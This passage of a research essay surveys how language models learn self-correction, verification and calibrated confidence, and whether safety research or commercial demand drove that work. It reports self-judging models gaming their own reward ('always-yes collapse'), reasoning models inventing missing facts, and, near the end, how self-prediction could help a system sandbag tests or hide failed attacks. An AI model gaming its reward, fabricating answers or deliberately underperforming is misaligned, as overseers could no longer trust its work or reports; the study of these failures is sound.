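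Training data was a far more reliable source of the word "wait". Of 14 models whose base versions did not write the word, 13 began to write it after developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, "wait" appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of text prediction and 4.03 times after the next stage, which used a selected mixture of data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 in the finished base model to 12.4.

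Rewarding correct answers can also remove the word "Wait" from a model's output. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and the model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't use the word once in about 3.1 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. A control run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to write shorter answers was not the cause. Perhaps the model had learned to write "Wait" without learning to check its work afterwards, so the word didn't help it reach correct answers.

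A calculation in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why rewards rarely create a new habit. When training penalises a token in a wrong answer, it raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities they already have. If "so" has a probability of 0.3 and "wait" has 0.001, the score for "so" rises 300 times as much. Zhu and colleagues also found that training models only on their wrong answers worked about as well as the full method, GRPO. Qwen3-4B reached 94.0 percent on a mathematics test when trained this way, against 93.9 percent with GRPO. They conclude that penalising wrong answers refines what a model already knows and adds no entirely new behaviour.

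Longer responses are also poor evidence of new self-correction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO, as commonly used, divides each answer's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. When the researchers removed this division, along with a division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not suffer.

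The evidence suggests that answer rewards usually amplify self-correction that a model has already picked up from text. However, Kou and colleagues counted words, which can miss checking that a model does without announcing it. Their reinforcement learning runs used English mathematics and models of at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion. The experiment is also becoming harder to repeat, because all four base models they tested from the newer Qwen3.5 family already write "wait".

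This does not shift much credit to safety research. Some of the text came from people showing their working, and some from developers who added reasoning traces because they wanted better reasoning. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output. In one of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, the use of "wait" rose from almost none to 3.25 per 1,000 tokens, and the MATH-500 score rose from 35.8 to 89.5 percent. Once one company releases a self-correcting model, others can copy the habit without rediscovering it.

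### Whether the written checking does any work

A model could write "let me check" many times without the checks changing anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often checks changed the answer in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 solutions from each to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find every possible final answer in a solution, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

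The 90 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a good check of a right answer should confirm it. The number of errors that survive matters more. If a model's first answer is right 75 times in 100 and reflection raises that to 78, reflection has corrected a net 3 of the 25 errors, a small gain for something that can take up to half of the model's output.

The models also rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. People usually check more when they feel unsure, so this pattern does not fit metacognition well. On hard problems, however, the models did more work before reaching a first answer, and Kang and colleagues' definition excludes any backtracking during that work. Under that definition, DeepSeek's "Wait, wait. Wait." would not count if the model had not yet reached a sum.

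Training on reflection still helped, mainly by improving the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues cut correct solutions off at the first through sixth appearance of an answer, then fine-tuned two models on the resulting sets of 28 million tokens each. The models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later correction for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that reflective solutions expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. If so, training on text full of self-checking can improve performance, which gives developers a reason to do it even when the resulting model rarely catches its own mistakes.

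Kou and colleagues tested whether revision words respond to errors at all. They gave OLMo-3 the correct opening steps of a solution, and a copy with one arithmetic error added, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word followed 47.1 percent of the openings with an error and 19.9 percent of those without one. Afterwards the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. Signal detection theory combines such rates into one measure of sensitivity:

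d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that wrote "wait" at random would score 0, and OLMo-3 rose from 0.77 to 1.29. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding correct answers can improve monitoring itself and not just increase the use of words like "wait", though it comes from a single training run. The researchers also planted the errors, and a model may find its own harder to notice.

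Other results conflict. The small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied were typically less accurate when they changed approach. Kou and colleagues cite one experiment in which suppressing words like "wait" barely reduced trained models' performance, and another, from 2026, in which turning points in the text coincided with changes in the model's beliefs as measured from its activations. These last two findings are compatible if the change happens in the activations and "wait" only reflects it, since removing the word would then do little harm.

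Studies that use a language model to count revisions need particular caution. For a set of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, a language model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0 to 12.9 percent during reinforcement learning, while human experts' labels for the same sentences showed a rise from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. Kang and colleagues used a language model for the easier task of finding answers, and human reviewers accepted 94 percent of a sample of the answers it found.

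### Rewarding the check itself

If rewards for correct answers leave checking weak, a developer can reward checking directly. In S²R, Ma and colleagues give the model a fixed routine in which it writes a solution and then a verdict on it, and tries again until the verdict is "correct".

The model first learns the routine from about 3,100 examples (for Qwen2.5-Math-7B), each containing one to four attempts. The researchers built these from the model's own failed solutions so that it would practise on mistakes it really makes. This fine-tuning trains the model to predict the verdicts and the final correct solution, but not the failed attempts, so that it learns to catch errors without learning to make them. The researchers preferred verdicts that tested an answer in a new way, because existing models tended to verify answers by solving the problem again.

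The next stage is reinforcement learning, which either rewards only the final answer or scores every step, a form of process supervision. In the step-by-step version, each solution earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each verdict on a solution earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. A model thus earns +1 for correctly rejecting its own wrong solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0 to 81.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 80.2 percent for the same model trained on a similar amount of another reasoning model's output. Step-by-step rewards improved accuracy at intermediate steps and may suit weaker models, while rewarding only the final answer worked well for stronger ones. Stronger models may therefore need less explicit teaching in how to check their work.

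*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes RISE, a method that needs no special starting examples. In each round, the model solves a batch of problems, then predicts the scores that a checking program gave some of its solutions. It earns a reward for each correct prediction. In the main experiments, the checking batch was an eighth the size of the solving batch.

The table compares the average results of RISE and of training on answers alone across five mathematics benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the solving rate, shows the score a model would get by rejecting everything it wrote, assuming it always put its answer in the required box. A model that approved everything would get a score equal to its solving rate.

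| Model size | Reward | Problems solved (%) | Own answers judged correctly (%) | Score for rejecting everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Answers only | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| 1.5 billion | RISE | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | Answers only | 32.5 | 35.8 | 67.5 |
| 3 billion | RISE | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | Answers only | 41.7 | 46.6 | 58.3 |
| 7 billion | RISE | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

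The models trained on answers alone judged their own work only 3 to 5 points better than if they had approved all of it. Models that approve nearly everything they write would score about this well, though the averages can't prove that these models did so. RISE improved the scores greatly, but the smallest model still did no better than if it had rejected everything. The two larger models beat that strategy by about 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence that they learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

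One problem in the paper shows how the quality of checking differs. It asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone proposed 222 and checked that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but not that it ended in 0, as every multiple of 30 must. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the last digit and the sum of the digits.

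Large improvements in checking raised problem-solving scores by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. Checking helped a little more when the 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem eight times and weighted its votes by its own verdicts. It then scored 49.8 percent, against 48.3 percent for the model trained on answers alone. On these figures, a developer interested only in test scores has some reason to reward verification, but not a strong one.

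When Liu and colleagues trained models to judge solutions saved from an earlier training run instead of fresh ones, the models solved problems about as well but judged their own work much less accurately. The mistakes a model needs to recognise change as it trains.

### When the model's own verdict is the reward

S²R and RISE both rely on a program that checks answers against the correct one. Most commercial tasks have no such program. A customer might ask for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", and a developer would often need a language model to judge the response. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, breaks each request into a checklist of requirements. The reward is the share that the judge marks as satisfied, so a response that meets two of the three requirements above earns 2/3.

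Using the same model as writer and judge saves the cost of a second model. It also gives the model a way to cheat. If θ stands for the model's weights, y for a response and R for the judge's score, training tries to maximise the average of R_θ(y) over responses drawn from the model, π_θ. By the product rule, the direction of improvement has two parts:

∇J = E[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

When a model shares weights with the judge that scores it, training makes highly rated responses more likely and also makes the judge more generous to whatever the model already writes. Both effects raise the measured reward, but only the first improves the work. The second doesn't occur with a fixed outside judge, because training doesn't change that judge.

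In an experiment by Dash and colleagues, the model came to approve almost everything, which they call "always-yes collapse". Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. A weak judge does not seem to be enough to cause this, because when the researchers used the starting model as a separate judge, the trained model still scored 73.8 percent after 200 steps.

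To stabilise the process, they also trained the model as a judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses, which it labelled only when repeated verdicts mostly agreed, and they penalised it for saying "yes" to items in responses that had failed overall. Too strong a penalty made the model too reluctant to approve good work. The best combination, with eight verdicts on each item, reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps. The same starting model reached 85.0 percent after 500 steps with a much larger separate judge, and 88.9 percent with the rule-based program.

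The examples with known labels hold the judge to a standard outside the model, as the checking program does in RISE. Without such a standard, training can reward a model for losing the ability to detect its own mistakes. Cohere had a commercial reason to prevent this, because a model that approves all its own work also gets worse at following instructions.

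## Training models to know when they are likely to be wrong

A model can't catch some errors by checking its answer, because it lacks the fact it would need. For example, rechecking won't help a model that never learned an obscure person's birthday. The model can still be useful to the person asking by saying "I don't know" or by attaching a low probability to its answer, but a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage it to do either.

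### How rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random date and zero by saying "I don't know." It therefore scores better by guessing, however little it knows.

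The same arithmetic applies in training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. It says "I don't know" twice, guesses wrong five times and guesses right once by luck. Under DeepSeek's algorithm, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The six guesses average +0.13, so the update shifts the model from saying "I don't know" toward guessing.

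A model trained only to predict text will be unable to answer some questions reliably. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so the model has to memorise them, and many appear too rarely in the training text for it to do so. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

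Their remedy is to charge for errors. The test states a confidence target t, awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80 percent sure would average +0.2, so it should answer. In the example with eight attempts, the same penalty gives each "I don't know" an advantage of +1.07 and the guesses an average of −0.36, so training now favors abstaining instead of guessing.

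Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident the model must be to answer, so that the same model can be cautious when a doctor asks and guess more freely in a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two training methods that instead fix the penalty in advance. TruthRL deducts one point per error, which teaches a model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method lets users set the confidence target and largely preserves the model's general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance,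 particularly in larger models.

Competition hinders this training more than technical difficulty does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a fabrication. A developer who taught a model to abstain would therefore lower its ranking.

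### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

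p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right averages a reward of 0.36 if it states 60 percent confidence and 0.20 if it states 100 percent.

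Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could answer every question with nonsense, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, encourage this. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, can favor nonsense even when combined with a reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer given with 60 percent confidence would average about −0.07, less than the zero a model could get for deliberate nonsense at zero confidence.

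Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. AUROC measures metacognitive sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

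| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for the model rewarded only for correct answers exactly match those of a model that reports 100 percent confidence every time. Such a model would be wrong 37 percent of the time on HotpotQA, giving a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's, but only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where its accuracy barely changed, its calibration error rose.

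The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the prompt, since prompting the answers-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The trained model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78) than the model trained to judge its own answers (0.67), but it required training and running a second large model.

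Well-calibrated confidence scores can improve a model's accuracy, which any developer would value. Damani and colleagues took several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

### Whether better reasoning brings better self-assessment

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining when they should, which suggests that pursuing capability does not automatically improve this kind of self-assessment. The benchmark, built at Meta, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, like how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight is not given. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were developed from, and they did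 worse even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain.

Two models are a small sample, and both learned to reason by imitating other models' reasoning, not by reinforcement learning. Better evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, an open project that released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised the rate of correct abstention, but the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered it. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already fallen sharply during fine-tuning.

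Noticing that a question omits the dog's weight takes careful reading more than self-knowledge. A model may also notice the problem and fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still don't say so, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

Sha and colleagues measured metacognitive sensitivity more directly in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, which covers five experiments on 17 models from five series. Reasoning ability rose with model size, but sensitivity did not, and in some series the smallest model had the highest sensitivity. The researchers attribute this to the large models' long reasoning, which improved their answers but made it harder for them to judge those answers. According to Liu and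 colleagues, training small models on large models' reasoning also reduced the small models' sensitivity. All the experiments used tasks with digits, so the result may not extend to factual questions or programming.

The M-ratio, meta-d′/d′, is the appropriate measure for comparing models of unequal skill. Here d′ measures performance on the task, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the model's. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the M-ratio is 0.5, and the model's confidence captures half the sensitivity that its answers imply. At a ratio of 1, it captures all of it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) used the ratio to compare GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 had a higher ratio than both in two of three tasks, with leads of 0.21 and 0.09 in one of them. But Mistral's ratio differed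 by 0.13 to 0.20 between some tasks, so the choice of task mattered about as much as the choice of model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. They switched off the models' reasoning, because a model that could reason first might solve the task and base its prediction on the result. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one generation to the next, but most still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

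In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Both models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, so the mistakes here came from inaccurate estimates.

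Barkan and colleagues tested reasoning models on longer programming tasks, where a model may use up to 70 tool calls and cannot work out the whole solution beforehand. After each call, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success. They expected reasoning models to do better, because training might have encouraged them to correct course. The four reasoning configurations did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, mainly because their confidence rose slowly on tasks they would eventually fail.

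Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count may be wrong, because two of the reasoning models have identical scores throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was right about as often as the ordinary version (72.7 percent against 71.8), but its calibration error was lower (0.042 against 0.129).

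To look for the cause, Yoon and colleagues interrupted reasoning models at different points and found that the models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on. Removing backtracking and exploration of alternatives from the text made calibration significantly worse. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the researchers showed them examples of such reasoning. This is good evidence that written reasoning, which capability training encourages, can supply information about whether an answer is right.

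The studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different abilities. Yoon and colleagues asked short questions and told the models to assess their confidence after reaching an answer, which several of the reasoning models rarely did until the researchers forced them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would admit doubt unprompted, and the models in the long programming tasks had to predict an outcome still many steps away. The advantage Yoon and colleagues found for reasoning models was less consistent for sensitivity than for calibration, since one ordinary model separated its right and wrong answers better than its reasoning counterpart on both sets of mathematics questions. Reasoning training thus seems to help a model assess a finished answer when asked, but not to make it volunteer its doubts or foresee failure.

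Models also do not reliably act on their confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with confidence in most models, but low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any of them. When confident, Anthropic's models often reasoned less, while several open models reasoned more.

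### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

Developers can train models directly for better self-assessment. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models and then examined what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict that probability before answering.

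The training appeared to work very well. On topics outside the training set, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from almost zero (0.04) to 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first figure uses the confidence the models stated in writing, while the second uses a probe, a simple formula that calculates confidence from a model's activations.

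But a model can predict its accuracy fairly well without detecting its errors. Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers, defined as

consistency = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose a model gives 97 percent to one of four options and 1 percent to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. If the favourite is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01.

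On medical topics outside the training set, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with how consistently it gave the same answer (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Most models showed the same pattern on the science questions. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99). When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science or medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead.

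Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to track their consistency early in training, which worked on every subject, and later learned to track their accuracy, which worked only on questions similar to those in training. They compare the first skill to looking inward, because the model uses how concentrated its own beliefs are. The second is more like learning one's track record on particular subjects, which an outside observer could do by watching the model answer questions.

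Calibration training is limited because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case the consistency of its answers will not reveal the error. People may have a similar limit. Yax and colleagues cite experiments in which people's confidence about perception followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

Consistency is nonetheless a real property of the model's own state, which makes the finding relevant to self-monitoring in the stricter sense. The researchers still found the signal when they moved the probe to the middle of the network, so the models were not just getting it from their final outputs. However, because the fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions, each was in effect a separate monitor for the original model rather than a model monitoring itself while it worked.

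*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also casts doubt on how much a model's confidence reflects its own abilities. Models largely agreed about which questions were hard, and after accounting for this agreement, the researchers found no sign that a model knew its own particular strengths and weaknesses. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because the reasoning models were solving the problems while giving their confidence, and a model can predict its success very well this way without introspection.

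### Who supplied the work

Safety researchers made two influential early contributions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence in its answers, using its actual accuracy as the target, according to Damani and colleagues. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, and trained them to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. The trained predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there, which anticipated the result of Yax and colleagues. Kadavath and colleagues said they hoped to lay the groundwork for "training more honest models".

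Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger models were already well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. Training on text prediction helps explain this, because it uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes miscalibrated probabilities throughout training. A capable base model therefore already has some of what it needs for self-assessment, though Damani and colleagues note that later reinforcement learning often erodes this.

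Researchers outside AI safety also worked on calibration. Brier's score was already more than 70 years old, and a standard paper on the calibration of neural networks dates from 2017. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, a 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues that Barkan and colleagues cite, examined calibration in language models a year before Anthropic did. Someone else would very probably have trained a language model to state its confidence soon afterwards.

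Demand for fewer fabrications then drew in companies. OpenAI researchers wrote most of the paper on guessing, Meta built AbstentionBench, and several of Yoon's co-authors work at the Korean company LG. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and DARPA, the American military research agency, funded Damani and colleagues. Their paper gives healthcare and law as settings where a model must communicate its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues say that fabrications make models less useful and reduce people's trust in them. This is both a commercial problem and a safety problem, so it's unclear from the affiliations alone which motive mattered more.

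Another way to separate the drivers is to check whether calibration improves with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of capability, then tested how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. If a safety score rises with capability, developers will improve it without any safety research, and the paper calls it "safetywashing" to present that improvement as progress in safety. Among the calibration measures, the Brier score correlated closely with capability, but calibration error did so much less.

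A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying its errors. Suppose two models always state a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, 70 percent for one and 90 percent for the other. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. The weaker model has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the stronger one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better, only because the stronger model is more accurate. Calibration error can mislead in the same way when a model is always certain, as it did for Damani and colleagues' answers-only model on HotpotQA.

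Newer evidence is mixed. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, reports that larger models tend to have both better calibration and better sensitivity, and GPT-5's M-ratios fit that account. But Sha and colleagues found no rise in sensitivity with size, Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no effect of size on abstention, and Barkan and colleagues found improvement only among Claude models. That last result is weak evidence for the influence of Anthropic's interest in safety, because the comparison covers only three families of models, which differ in many ways, and Claude models did badly in the longer programming tasks.

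On this evidence, capability work supplies much of the information that models need to assess themselves, but they learn to express it reliably only when trained to. Companies have good reason to pay for that training, so safety research probably brought it forward by a few years at most. The argument that safety research contributed more is based on benchmarks. Three years after the work by Kadavath and colleagues, nearly all the benchmarks developers used to compare models still rewarded guessing, so demand for reliable models had not yet changed how the industry evaluated them.

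Some safety researchers also have reasons to be wary of models that can predict their own errors. Barkan and colleagues, whose work was funded by a training programme for safety researchers, point out that an AI system attempting a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can tell beforehand which actions will fail and expose it. A system that hides its abilities by aiming for a low score on a test must also know which questions it could have answered. An overconfident system would miss its target score, probably by enough for the testers to notice.

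## Why builders of AI agents pay for self-assessment

Benchmarks may reward guessing, but a customer who leaves a model to work alone for hours has to deal with the results of its wrong guesses. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a terminal that runs code, to carry out a job over many steps. A reader may notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may base its later steps on it.

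### When checking pays

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing 100 steps without an error. If it catches and repairs 80 percent of its errors, only 0.2 percent of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors rises to about 82 percent (0.998¹⁰⁰). It can then finish 500 steps about as reliably as it used to finish 100. On a 10-step job, the same skill raises the chance only from about 90 to 98 percent.

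These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. But in real jobs, a misread instruction at the start can spoil everything after it, while a typo in a comment does no harm.

Checking also costs money, much of it spent on false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 5 percent of correct steps, a 100-step job produces 5.75 alarms on average, and 4.95 of them are false because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. If each check costs 5 cents of computing and each alarm costs $2 in rework or somebody's time, checking adds $16.50 to the job. Checking raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, so it is worth the money if a finished job is worth more than about $36. On a 10-step job worth $5, checking costs $1.65 and adds about 38 cents in value on average.

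False alarms can do damage too. If roughly one in six leads the agent to break a correct step by trying to repair it, the agent adds as many errors as it fixes.

A second check is worth less than the first. If it independently caught 80 percent of the remaining errors, the success rate would rise from 82 to 96 percent, and at these prices the check would pay for itself only on jobs worth more than about $108. It would add nothing if it missed the same errors as the first check.

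An agent faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to ask the user a question. Suppose it has to choose between two readings of a request, a wrong guess wastes $40 of work, and an interruption costs the user $3. It should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 7.5 percent (3/40), so it should ask if it is 90 percent likely to be right and carry on if it is 95 percent likely. An overconfident agent will get this wrong even if it weighs the costs perfectly, much as GPT-4.1 did with the contracts Barkan and colleagues offered it.

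The value of self-assessment also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of its tasks may be useful as an assistant whose output a person approves, but unacceptable if it works unattended. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

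### What agents on the market do

In a 2025 guide for developers, Anthropic said that as autonomous tasks get longer, its models need to verify their work without continuous human feedback. Its newer models do this unprompted. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises customers to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer", because the model already checks and the extra check wastes tokens without improving quality. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can run broader tests than small coding tasks require, and supplies a prompt to limit this.

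This advice is consistent with the arithmetic for short jobs and second checks. Astra's unnecessary testing also suggests that it does some of its checking out of habit. A model that adjusted its effort to its own uncertainty should need fewer reminders that a change is trivial.

The guides give similar advice about when a model should stop to ask the user a question. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and offers prompts for customers who find that it stops too often. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to stop only for a significant change of scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. Another OpenAI prompt includes the words "Do not second guess yourself". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a similar list, plus a reminder for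 unattended jobs that nobody is there to answer. OpenAI has also reduced the delay questions cause in Codex, its coding product, by letting Astra continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

An agent that can't finish a task can pass it to a person. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that answers "I don't know" when key patient information is missing and sends the case to a clinician.

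Companies advertise self-checking to customers. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* promises a model that "questions and verifies its own work" and flags results that don't reproduce. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* makes a similar promise to office workers, whose tasks include redlining contracts and preparing board presentations.

The companies also present some of this behaviour as safety. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls recognising and acting on uncertainty "an important safety property", and says Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. OpenAI mentions Astra's focused questions in a paragraph that introduces the model as the company's "most aligned model yet". The commercial and safety motives diverge over how often an agent should stop. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts for more autonomous work instructs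 Astra not to add warnings or approval steps "due to hypothetical risk". Some customers evidently want fewer interruptions than the default, while a safety researcher might want more.

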